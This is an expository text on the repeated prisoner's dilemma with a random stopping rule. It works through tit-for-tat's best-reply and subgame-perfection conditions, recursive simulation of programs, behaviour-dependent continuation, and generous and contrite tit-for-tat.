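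Swapping the two numbers gives the same factor and the same incentives, though the game would now last twenty rounds on average instead of five. An observer therefore cannot tell from play alone how much of a player's discounting comes from impatience and how much from the risk of a stop. In a laboratory session, β should be close to 1, because the rounds are minutes apart and players are paid at the end. Some experimenters use the equivalence between discounting and the risk of a stop to guarantee a certain number of rounds. They shrink the payoffs by a factor of δ after each guaranteed round, then hold the payoffs constant and let the game end at random. For a risk-neutral player, each round has the same weight as it would with a random stop from the beginning, and the experimenter never ends up with a one-round game.

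### Unknown endings and known limits

Under the random stopping rule, a game can run to any length, which is not true of every game with an uncertain end. At δ = 0.8, the chance of passing round 1,000 is about 1 in 10⁹⁷, but a player who got there would still expect four more rounds.

If δ stays at 0.8 but both players know that the game will stop after round five at the latest, backward induction works again. Both will defect in round five if they reach it, so a move in round four affects only that round's points, however likely round five is. Both therefore defect in round four too, and so on back to the start, which makes constant defection the only subgame perfect equilibrium again. The argument doesn't depend on the value of δ, so it also holds for a continuation probability of 0.99 and a limit of a million rounds.

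Practical reasons can easily lead experimenters to add a limit like this. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, and ended after round 30 if it got that far. With a stopping probability of 0.10, about 4.7 percent of matches would reach round 30. Backward induction applies in full if the players know about the limit, but if they know only the stopping probability, they have no last round to reason from.

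The incentive to exploit such a limit is tiny, however. Against grim trigger, a player who knows about it can gain 2 points by defecting in round 30, but has only a 4.7 percent chance of reaching that round. That adds about 0.09 points to an expected total of nearly 29. As in the hundred-round game at RAND, the exact equilibrium changes completely, but a player who ignores it loses very little.

Some philosophers have argued that real interactions always have a known limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to Gregory Kavka and John Carroll and illustrates it with a shopkeeper and a customer. The shopkeeper can make at most one sale a second and will not live a thousand years, so the two cannot do business more than 10¹² times. Both know this, so it seems they should defect in transaction 10¹², therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

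According to the encyclopedia, however, this description doesn't fit the random stopping rule. With a fixed δ, the chance of another sale is never zero, even after a thousand years. If the chance eventually reaches zero and the players know all the continuation probabilities from the beginning, they know exactly which transaction is the last possible one. The story is plausible because people are sure there is some limit but don't know where it lies, which is different from knowing all the continuation probabilities. Lawrence Becker and Ann Cudd pointed out that the induction could also start without a limit, if the players knew that from a certain round on the chance of continuing would stay too low to deter defection. But the shopkeeper and the customer would each have to calculate that day precisely and expect the other to have done the same.

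A related worry about experiments is that nobody believes a laboratory session could still be running next year. Dal Bó and Fréchette answer that someone still playing on the last day of the year would hardly be certain that another round was impossible. They take more seriously the worry that people may not believe the exact δ they are given, because servers crash and buildings close. This makes comparisons between a higher and a lower δ more trustworthy than predictions that depend on its precise value. Dal Bó and Fréchette also report that cooperation doesn't collapse towards the end of random-stop sessions as it does in games with a known last round.

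An experimenter can also fix the length in advance and not tell the players. Unlike a random stop with a known probability, this gives them no δ. They have to guess the length, and two players can guess differently without knowing what the other thinks. If a player considers every length from one to ten rounds equally likely, the chance of another round is 9/10 after round one, 1/2 after round nine and zero after round ten. If both players hold this belief and know that they share it, the game again has a known maximum length. With other beliefs, the chance of another round could stay constant or rise, so the theory can't predict play without assumptions about what the players believe.

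Whether a match has an upper limit depends on what the players know. Axelrod's entrants knew only the stopping probability, so for them the match had no upper limit. A program with his list of match lengths built in could have defected in round 308, the last round of the longest match, without risking retaliation.

### Simulation in place of repetition

The mathematics of the random stop also applies when the players play for real only once. Kovarik and colleagues consider two computer programs about to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Because the players are programs, a device can simulate their encounter and show them the result before they move.

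One simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated programs have no device of their own, a program that sees a result can infer that it is in the real game. Nobody will respond to its move, so it does best to defect, whatever happened in the simulation. The simulated moves then have no influence on the real ones, as in a two-round game in which only the second round counts toward the score.

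So Kovarik and colleagues put the device inside the simulation as well. Each time the programs are about to move, there is a probability δ that the device simulates the whole situation, including another copy of the device. Otherwise, with probability 1 − δ, it runs no simulation and the programs have to move immediately. If the device runs twice and then stops, the innermost pair of programs move without any simulated results. The middle pair move after receiving the innermost pair's moves, and the real pair move after receiving the moves of both simulated pairs. Only the real pair's moves earn points.

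The programs get the same information as they would in a repeated game. The innermost simulation corresponds to round one, and the real encounter to the last round. A program given two earlier results cannot determine whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that another pair will observe, just as a player in round three cannot tell whether there will be a round four.

Suppose both programs use grim trigger, δ is 0.8, and one of them has seen only cooperation so far. There is a 0.2 chance that its current move is the real one, in which case defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. There is a 0.8 chance that it is in a simulation, in which case the pairs further out will see the defection and defect too, and the real payoff will be 1 point instead of 3. On average, defecting gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the program does better to cooperate.

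The theorem covers any game with finitely many moves and any δ below 1. By this theorem, a game with recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to the same game repeated with a random stop, and so also to an endless repetition with discounting. The proof has two steps:

- Compare the simulation game with a random-stop game that pays only for the last round. A given sequence of n pairs of moves has the same probability in both, namely δ^(n−1)(1 − δ) times the chance that the strategies produce those moves. The final pair of moves determines the payoff in both. These two games are therefore realisation-equivalent.
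- Paying only for the last round gives round t a weight of δ^(t−1)(1 − δ). That is the ordinary discount weight multiplied by 1 − δ, which is the same for every round, so it changes the scale of the payoffs but not which strategy earns more.

The second step is the same fact that makes last-round payment work in the laboratory.

The theorem assumes that the simulations copy the programs faithfully, that both programs receive the same results, and that a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated. It also assumes that only real payoffs count. Kovarik and colleagues think that whether programs can detect a simulation is a serious practical question, and that the answer depends on how much contact they have with the outside world. In their example of an easy case, Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. They authorise a third person, Cecile,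 to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each submits a program that reads a list of earlier results and returns an amount. Cecile runs the programs on her own computer, where they receive no other information that could reveal a simulation. If the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

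A fixed δ also requires that there be no limit on the number of nested simulations. Suppose the device can run at most three, each with probability 0.8 if the one before it ran. The result is a repeated game of up to four rounds with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. (Kovarik and colleagues give these weights for a sequence with four chances of 0.8, but four would make five rounds.) A program given three earlier results must be in the real game, so it defects. Backward induction then removes cooperation at every level, as it does in a random-stop game with a known maximum.

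Even with no limit, simulation does not guarantee cooperation, and neither does repetition. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium whatever the value of δ. Some lopsided arrangements are also equilibria if δ is high enough. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one program threatens permanent defection to make the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

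## What tit-for-tat earns when the game may stop

Suppose a player knows that the rival uses tit-for-tat, and that after each round the game continues with probability δ. The player can then predict all of the rival's moves and calculate what any plan would earn. The plans that matter are always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation.

### Three totals

A player who always cooperates gets R in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the expected total is

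R/(1 − δ).

Tit-for-tat earns the same total against another tit-for-tat player, because neither ever defects.

A player who always defects gets T in round one and P in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the total is

T + δP/(1 − δ).

An alternating player defects in the odd rounds and cooperates in the even ones. The rival copies each move one round late, so the player earns T, S, T, S and so on. A pair of rounds is worth T + δS at its start, and after starting one pair the players reach the next with probability δ². The total is

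(T + δS)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

With the standard payoffs, the totals are:

| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself. Cooperating against it earns one point more than constant defection, but alternating earns 0.31 more than cooperating. Cooperating does at least as well as both other plans only when δ is at least 2/3.

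For general payoffs, multiply both sides of each comparison by the denominator. Cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting if R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

It earns at least as much as alternating if R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. Tit-for-tat can be a best reply to itself only if δ is at least as large as both:

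δ ≥ max{(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)}.

The condition under which alternating does no better than always cooperating can also be written as δ(R − S) ≥ T − R. A player who defects once gains T − R immediately. To win back the rival's cooperation, the player has to cooperate in the next round while the rival retaliates. If that round happens, the player earns S instead of R, so the expected loss is δ(R − S). The rival then cooperates again, as before the defection. Alternating repeats this trade, so if the trade raises the player's expected payoff once, it does so every time.

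### Why no other plan needs checking

A player could also defect three times and then cooperate twice, or follow some longer pattern. To rule these out, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the choice of a reply to tit-for-tat as a decision problem with two states. The state is the rival's next move, which tit-for-tat copies from the player's previous move. The player starts in state C because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. Cooperating leads to state C in the next round, and defecting leads to state D.

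Let V(C) and V(D) be the most that a player can expect to earn from the current round onwards, starting in each state. Then

V(C) = max{R + δV(C), T + δV(D)}

V(D) = max{S + δV(C), P + δV(D)}.

In both lines, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect.

Nothing about the past matters except the state. The rival's later moves depend only on the state and on what the player does from now on, and the chance of another round is always δ. So if defecting is the best choice in state C in round one, it is also the best choice in state C in round fifty, and the player loses nothing by always making the same choice in the same state. With two choices in each of two states, that leaves four plans:

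| Choice in state C | Choice in state D | What the player does from round one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always cooperates |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperates |
| Defect | Cooperate | Alternates |
| Defect | Defect | Always defects |

A player who cooperates in state C never enters state D, so the top two plans give the same result. The highest possible total is therefore always one of the three above, and the condition for tit-for-tat to be a best reply to itself is sufficient as well as necessary.

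The equations can also be solved by repeated calculation, without listing any plans. Begin with a game that can last only one round, in which the player defects and gets 5 points in state C or 1 in state D. Put these numbers into the right-hand sides to get the best totals for a game of at most two rounds, and keep going. With δ = 0.6, this gives:

| Most rounds possible | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|
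| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7.16 | 4.08 |
| No limit | 7.8125 | 4.6875 |

Garrido-Merchán gets the numbers in the last row by this method, which computer scientists call *value iteration*. Comparing the two moves in each state confirms them. In state C, defecting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 7.8125, while cooperating is worth 3 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 7.6875. In state D, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 7.8125 = 4.6875, while defecting is worth 1 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 3.8125. So the best reply is to defect in state C and cooperate in state D, which means alternating.

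Northwestern University's lecture handout *Repeated Strategic Game* also checks the deviation of defecting k times in a row and then cooperating, which it notes the course textbook ignores. The textbook can safely do so because of the two-state argument. If a second defection in a row is worth making, so is a third, because the player is in state D both times. With the standard payoffs, one defection followed by a return to cooperation breaks even at δ = 0.667, two at 0.549 and three at 0.520. The break-even δ keeps falling towards 0.5, the threshold for never returning, so a single defection is always the hardest of these to deter.

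### When tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger

Against grim trigger, a player who has defected once can never win back the rival's cooperation, so the best continuation is to defect for the rest of the game. That leaves only one comparison, and grim trigger is a best reply to itself if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Tit-for-tat has to meet the same condition and the one for alternating. The second is stricter if R − S is smaller than T − P, which is the same as

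T + S > R + P.

The standard payoffs satisfy this, since 5 is greater than 4, so tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 2/3, while grim trigger needs only 1/2. If S were −1 instead of 0, both rules would need at least 1/2.

The two sums are equal in a family of games. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, and Rose would prefer his. Each can keep their own cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at k times as much, then T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0, so T + S = R + P. If they could repeat the exchange with new caps each time, both thresholds would be 1/k. Tit-for-tat would need δ to be at least 1/2 if each valued the other's cap twice as much as their own, and at least 0.8 if each valued it a quarter more.

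The Northwestern University handout uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the two sums are also equal and both thresholds are 1/2. At exactly δ = 1/2, every plan against tit-for-tat earns 4 points, because cooperating and defecting are worth the same in each state. In state C, cooperating is worth 2 + ½ × 4 and defecting is worth 3 + ½ × 2, both of which equal 4. In state D, cooperating is worth ½ × 4 and defecting is worth 1 + ½ × 2, both of which equal 2.

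Garrido-Merchán explains the gap between 2/3 and 1/2 by saying that tit-for-tat punishes less than grim trigger because it punishes for only one period. This can't be the full explanation, because tit-for-tat responds the same way under the handout's payoffs, where there is no gap. The punishment also continues until the rival cooperates and accepts S for a round. If S is low enough, returning to cooperation is no more attractive than defecting for the rest of the game.

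It helps to compare tit-for-tat with rules that punish for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again whatever the rival has done in the meantime. The table gives the lowest δ at which each rule is a best reply to itself:

| Response to a defection | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for one round, then cooperate regardless | None below 1 | None below 1 |
| Defect for two rounds, then cooperate regardless | 0.62 | 0.62 |
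| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A rule that always forgives after one round never deters defection with these payoffs. A rival that always defects earns T and P in turn, which average exactly R. Because T comes first and the game may stop before P follows, the rival expects to earn more this way than by cooperating. Tit-for-tat's retaliation can also last just one round, but to end it the rival must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, earning only S in that round.

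### Always defecting is an equilibrium too

Always defecting is also a best reply to itself for any δ, because cooperating with a constant defector lowers a player's payoff by P − S in that round and never changes the defector's later moves.

The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 for discounted games with any number of players, shows that many other outcomes are possible. With the standard payoffs, it covers every pair of average payoffs per round that the players could produce by mixing the four results of a round and that gives each of them more than 1 point. For each such pair, some subgame perfect equilibrium has those averages if δ is close enough to 1 and both players can see a shared random signal. Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player can average about 4.33 points while the other averages 1.01. Both cooperate in about a third of the rounds, and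 the first exploits the second in the rest. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would lead to mutual defection and 1 point a round.

So a high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't tell a player what to expect from the rival. Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. With δ = 0.8, a player's expected total in one game is:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
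|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 15 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 9 | 5 |

Tit-for-tat gets 4 points against a defector because it earns nothing in round one and then 1 point in each later round. If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat and players meet at random, tit-for-tat earns more on average than constant defection when

15p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 5(1 − p),

or p > 1/7. With other payoffs, let G be the advantage of tit-for-tat over constant defection against a tit-for-tat rival, here 6 points. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses P − S by comparison, here 1 point. If G is positive, the break-even share is (P − S)/(P − S + G).

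If the more successful rule spreads, a population will end up with only tit-for-tat players when more than one in seven start out that way, and with only defectors when fewer do. A single tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors earns 4 points a game while the others earn 5, so it is hard to see how cooperation could begin.

Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested in 1981 that the first cooperators might arrive in a cluster, for instance as relatives or neighbours, and so meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose tit-for-tat players are so rare that defectors almost never meet one, but each plays a share p of its games against other tit-for-tat players. The defectors get 5 points a game from each other. The tit-for-tat players average 15p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 5 if p exceeds 1/11. This threshold is lower than the 1/7 needed under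 random meeting, because the defectors now have almost no tit-for-tat players to exploit.

| δ | Share of tit-for-tat players needed if players meet at random | Share of games that newcomers must play with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0.8 | 1/7 | 1/11 |
| 0.9 | 1/17 | 1/21 |

Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. In a population of tit-for-tat players at δ = 0.8, the residents get 15 points from each other. Each defector in an entering cluster gets 9 points from each resident and only 5 from each fellow defector, so defectors do worse the more they meet each other.

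These calculations cover only two rules. At δ = 0.6, a cluster of tit-for-tat players could establish itself among defectors and eventually replace them, but a newcomer that alternated between defecting and cooperating would then earn 7.81 points against tit-for-tat players, who earn 7.5 against each other. A population of tit-for-tat players is safe from every other rule only if δ is at least 2/3.

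### When the chance of another round changes

So far, δ has been the same after every round. *Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (2021) defines a more general repeated game in which the chance of continuing can differ from round to round. This includes games with a constant δ and games of fixed length, where the chance is 1 after every round before the last and 0 after the last.

Write δₜ for the chance that another round follows round t. A player facing tit-for-tat can defect in round t and return to cooperation in round t + 1. This gains T − R immediately and costs R − S in the next round, if there is one. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best reply to itself only if

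δₜ(R − S) ≥ T − R

for every round t that the game can reach. With the standard payoffs, the chance of another round must be at least 2/3 after every round.

If T + S ≥ R + P, as with the standard payoffs, this condition is also sufficient. A player who plans to defect several times in a row before cooperating again can drop the last defection. This loses P − S in that round but brings back the rival's cooperation one round sooner, which is worth δₜ(R − S). Since P − S is no larger than T − R, the condition ensures that the player doesn't lose by the change. The player can remove the defections one at a time until none are left. A plan never to cooperate again fares no better, because it earns almost the same as a plan to resume cooperating in a very late round that the game is unlikely to reach.

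Tit-for-tat can fail to be a best reply to itself even when the average chance of continuing is high. Suppose the chance is 0.9 after every odd round and 0.6 after every even round, which averages 0.75. A player who defects in round two and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points and loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, so defecting is worthwhile. Grim trigger is still a best reply to itself, because a defection in round two would lose the player 2 points in every later round, of which there are about 2.5 on average. Tit-for-tat deters defection mainly through the next round, so it is vulnerable whenever that round is doubtful, while grim trigger can make up for the doubt with punishment in the rounds after it.

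In *Reciprocal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated with random horizon*, Manuel and Tejada (1995) study two tit-for-tat players when the length of the game need not follow a geometric distribution. They derive necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for cooperation, and apply them to distributions with a steadily rising or falling *failure rate*. The failure rate is the chance that the game ends after the current round, given that it has lasted this long, or 1 − δₜ. With the standard payoffs, cooperation requires that the failure rate never exceed 1/3.

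The problem comes late in the game if the failure rate rises, and at the start if it falls. The rate rises, for example, when every length from one to ten rounds is equally likely, and the condition then first fails in round nine. For a falling rate, suppose half of all new acquaintances never meet again, but those who meet a second time have a 0.9 chance of meeting again after each meeting. A player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player expects 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 points. Defecting at the first meeting and cooperating from then on gives 5 + 0.5 × 27 = 18.5.

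Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, ask when any subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain cooperation, whether or not the players use tit-for-tat. They divide the probability that the game ends in round t + 1 by the probability that it ends in round t, and show that, for games with finitely many moves, the answer depends on how this ratio behaves as t grows. If the ratio shrinks to zero, cooperation is impossible. With a constant δ, the ratio is always δ.

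The ratio does shrink to zero for a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of random events. With a mean of 100 rounds, most games last between 80 and 120. There is no maximum length, but the chance of another round keeps falling, and it drops below 2/3 shortly before round 150. Fewer than one game in 100,000 would reach round 150. Eventually the chance of another round stays too low to deter defection, and Becker and Cudd noted that backward induction needs no maximum length in that case. Arribas and Urbano also find that some of these distributions allow cooperation if the players can choose from a continuous range of moves.

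### When the chance of another round depends on conduct

People often stop dealing with someone who has cheated them. Thomas and Feldman (1988), in *Behavior-Dependent Contexts for Repeated Plays of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, model this by letting the game continue with probability w after a cooperative move and u after a defection. In one version, players assume that the chance of continuing depends on their own move, and in the second, on the other player's.

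Take the version with the player's own move, and let w = 0.6 and u = 0.2. The two-state argument still works, because the player's choice determines both the next state and the chance of reaching it. With the standard payoffs, the totals against tit-for-tat are:

| Plan | Formula | Constant chance of 0.6 | 0.6 after cooperating, 0.2 after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − w) | 7.50 | 7.50 |
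| Always defect | T + uP/(1 − u) | 6.50 | 5.25 |
| Alternate | (T + uS)/(1 − uw) | 7.81 | 5.68 |

Tit-for-tat is now a best reply to itself, although it isn't at a constant 0.6. A much smaller drop would be enough. With w at 0.6, cooperating does at least as well as the other plans if u is at most 5/9, or about 0.56.

Thomas and Feldman also find that for some payoffs, if (1 − w)/(1 − u) is extreme enough, always defecting stops being stable while tit-for-tat remains so. Cooperation could then start among defectors without a cluster. The reason is that a player who cooperates with a defector loses points in that round but makes further rounds more likely. A player who always defects against a defector expects P/(1 − u). Playing tit-for-tat gives S + wP/(1 − u), which is higher if

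(1 − w)/(1 − u) < S/P.

This can't happen with the standard payoffs, because S is 0. But if every payoff is 1 point higher (6, 4, 2 and 1), with w = 0.8 and u = 0.2, then constant defection earns 2.5 points against a defector and tit-for-tat earns 3.

If δ were constant, adding a point to every payoff would not change the players' choices, because each plan's total would rise by the same 1/(1 − δ). Here the extra point favours whichever plan keeps the game going longer, so an analyst needs to know how good each result is compared with not playing at all, as well as the differences between the payoffs.

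If the chance of continuing depends on the other player's move instead, players have less reason to cooperate. Against a constant defector, the game is equally likely to stop whatever the player does, so cooperating always loses points. Defecting against tit-for-tat also becomes less risky, because the chance of continuing falls only after the rival retaliates. Suppose w = 0.44 and u = 0, with the standard payoffs. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 5.36 points in either version. Defecting earns 5 if the player's own defection ends the game. If only the rival's defection ends it, defecting earns 5 points plus a 0.44 chance of one more, which averages 5.44 and is better than cooperating.

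## After a defection: credibility, mistakes and forgiveness

The totals so far assume that players always make the move that their rule requires. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and have always cooperated, until Ann defects by mistake. In the next round Ben copies her defection, while Ann copies his cooperation. Then they swap roles, and they keep swapping until the game stops:

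| | Slip | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move (points) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) |
| Ben's move (points) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) |

From the round of the slip onward, Ann expects (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) points and Ben expects (S + δT)/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.8 these are 13.89 and 11.11, while each would expect 15 without the slip. Ann's mistake lowers her expected total by 1.11 points and Ben's by 3.89.

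A second mistake restores cooperation if the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident. If the other player defects by accident instead, both then defect until somebody makes another mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two tit-for-tat players who make any mistakes at all in an endless game end up averaging (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who move at random. The decline to this average takes longer when mistakes are rarer.

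Mistakes lower tit-for-tat's average score less when the game is likely to end before one happens. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake on each move, two tit-for-tat players average 2.53 points a round at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.8 they average 2.95, because about nine games in ten end before either player makes a mistake.

### Is the threat credible?

If Ben retaliates after Ann's slip and both then keep to tit-for-tat, he expects 13.89 points from that round onwards. If he ignores the slip and cooperates, he expects 15. But only the prospect of retaliation deters Ann from defecting on purpose, and if she knows that Ben would rather not retaliate, she has little reason to fear it. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to exclude equilibria that depend on threats like this one, as Szabó and Fáth recount.

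To test whether tit-for-tat is subgame perfect, it is enough to check whether a player can gain by departing from the rule once and then returning to it. Under the rule, each move depends only on the previous round, so there are four cases. The table shows the points for δ = 0.8.

| Last round (own move, rival's move) | Follow tit-for-tat | Depart once | Following is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | R/(1 − δ) = 15 | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) = 13.89 | δ(R − S) ≥ T − R |
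| C, D | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) = 13.89 | R/(1 − δ) = 15 | δ(R − S) ≤ T − R |
| D, C | (S + δT)/(1 − δ²) = 11.11 | P/(1 − δ) = 5 | δ(T − P) ≥ P − S |
| D, D | P/(1 − δ) = 5 | (S + δT)/(1 − δ²) = 11.11 | δ(T − P) ≤ P − S |

The first two conditions can both hold only if δ = (T − R)/(R − S), and the last two only if δ = (P − S)/(T − P). In each fraction, the numerator and denominator add up to T − S. The fractions are therefore equal only if their numerators are equal, which means T − R = P − S, or

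T + S = R + P.

With the standard payoffs, the first pair of conditions requires δ = 2/3 and the second requires δ = 1/4, so tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is subgame perfect at δ = 1/2 and nowhere else. At that value every plan against tit-for-tat earns the same, so Ben would lose nothing by retaliating.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the same result and call the equilibrium "accidental". Their argument also explains why tit-for-tat fails. A tit-for-tat rival responds only to my last move, so if I cooperated in the last round, I face the same decision whether the rival cooperated or defected. Under tit-for-tat, I cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, and both choices can be right only if they earn the same.

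The problem affects every deterministic rule that responds only to the rival's moves, no matter how many past moves it uses. Kalai and colleagues prove that if one player uses such a rule, the equilibrium stays subgame perfect under small changes in the other player's discount factor only if both players always defect. This result does not apply to grim trigger because grim trigger also responds to the player's own defections. After any defection, each player expects the other to defect for the rest of the game, so defecting is the best reply.

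### Does it matter if nobody makes mistakes?

If both players follow tit-for-tat perfectly, neither has to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one tit-for-tat player defecting against another as happening "per impossibile". For such players, a Nash equilibrium may be enough to sustain cooperation, and with the standard payoffs, mutual tit-for-tat is one whenever δ is at least 2/3.

This defence fails once players can make mistakes, because every history then has some chance of occurring. A player's plan for the round after a defection now affects their expected score for the whole game, so a bad plan can prevent the strategies from forming even a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong and δ = 0.8. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always tries to cooperate expects 14.83 points, while another tit-for-tat player expects 14.75. The difference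 is small because the games are short. In an endless game with very rare mistakes, the unconditional cooperator would average nearly 3 points a round and the tit-for-tat player 2.25. Unconditional cooperators could therefore spread among tit-for-tat players, and once there were enough of them, defectors could thrive by exploiting them.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses a strict test of stability that allows for mistakes. A rule is *evolutionarily stable* by this test if, in a population that follows it with occasional mistakes, any departure from the rule in any situation earns less. Tit-for-tat never passes, because a player whose opponent has just defected by mistake does better to cooperate than to retaliate.

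### Generous tit-for-tat

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections at random. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the rival cooperates, and cooperates with probability α_D after the rival defects. As a reactive strategy, this is (1, α_D). If two such players fall into alternating retaliation, the player whose turn it is to retaliate forgives with probability α_D, and the first time one forgives, both return to cooperation. In a long enough game, an accidental defection leads to (1 − α_D)/α_D retaliations on average, which is two if α_D is 1/3 and five if it is 1/6.

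Too much forgiveness makes deliberate defection profitable. A single defection gains T − R, as it does against tit-for-tat, but the rival now retaliates only with probability 1 − α_D. The defection doesn't pay if

δ(1 − α_D)(R − S) ≥ T − R,

which gives an upper limit on forgiveness:

α_D ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)).

A permanent defector gets T in the first round and then, in each later round, T with probability α_D and P otherwise. Cooperating does at least as well as this if

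α_D ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

No other pattern of play needs checking, because the rival's chance of cooperating still depends only on the player's last move. With the standard payoffs, the limits are:

| δ | Average rounds | Largest α_D that deters one defection | Largest α_D that deters permanent defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
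| 0.99 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The limit for a single defection is always the lower of the two here, so it is the one that applies. If S were below −1, permanent defection would set the limit instead. Either way, the more likely the game is to stop, the less a player can forgive while still deterring defection. At δ = 2/3, tit-for-tat only just deters a defection even by retaliating every time, so a player cannot forgive at all.

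As δ approaches 1, the lower of the two limits becomes the formula Per Molander published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his formula and states that, with the standard payoffs, the player forgives 25 percent of defections. The formula gives 1/3 for those payoffs, and Boerlijst and colleagues give the same figure.

At δ = 0.8 the most a player can forgive is one defection in six, which repairs only a little of the damage from a slip. If Ann and Ben both follow the rule, she expects 15 points from her slip onwards and he expects 12, compared with 13.89 and 11.11 under tit-for-tat. Ann loses nothing because a single defection breaks even at the limit. Forgiveness also doesn't make the threat credible, because at any α_D below the limit Ben would still do better to forgive Ann every time. The limit deters only rivals who know α_D or can estimate it from play.

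Some evidence suggests that generosity helps with human partners. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that mistakes lowered people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity as the remedy. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran an experiment in which some moves differed from the ones players chose. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing.

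### Contrite tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat treats accidental and deliberate defections alike. Robert Sugden proposed a rule, known as contrite tit-for-tat, that instead has a player who defects by accident accept retaliation without retaliating in turn. Each player has a *standing*, good or bad, which both can work out from past moves. A player who cooperates is then in good standing. A player who defects is then in bad standing, unless the defection was justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and the rival was not. A contrite tit-for-tat player starts in good standing and defects only when that is justified.

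When Ann slips, she falls into bad standing. In the next round she cooperates and Ben defects, which he can do without losing his own standing. Her cooperation restores her good standing, so Ben retaliates only once and both cooperate from the following round on.

This also makes the threat credible. Ann will not hold Ben's retaliation against him, so at δ = 0.8 he expects 5 + 12 = 17 points if he retaliates and 3 + 12 = 15 if he forgives. Ann expects 0 + 12 = 12 points if she accepts the retaliation. If she defects again, she gets 1 point now but stays in bad standing and faces the same choice next round, so she expects 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6. With the standard payoffs, contrite tit-for-tat is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 2/3, the same value that tit-for-tat needs just to be a Nash equilibrium.

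The drawback is that both players must agree on what happened. Suppose Ben wrongly believes that Ann defected. He retaliates, but Ann sees his defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Ben takes this for a second offence, and the two alternate just as tit-for-tat players do, each convinced of being in the right. Boyd and Mathew (2021) regard such misperceptions as harder to deal with than slips that the player notices. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift can correct these errors when they are rare, but nobody had shown that either rule sustains cooperation when they are frequent.

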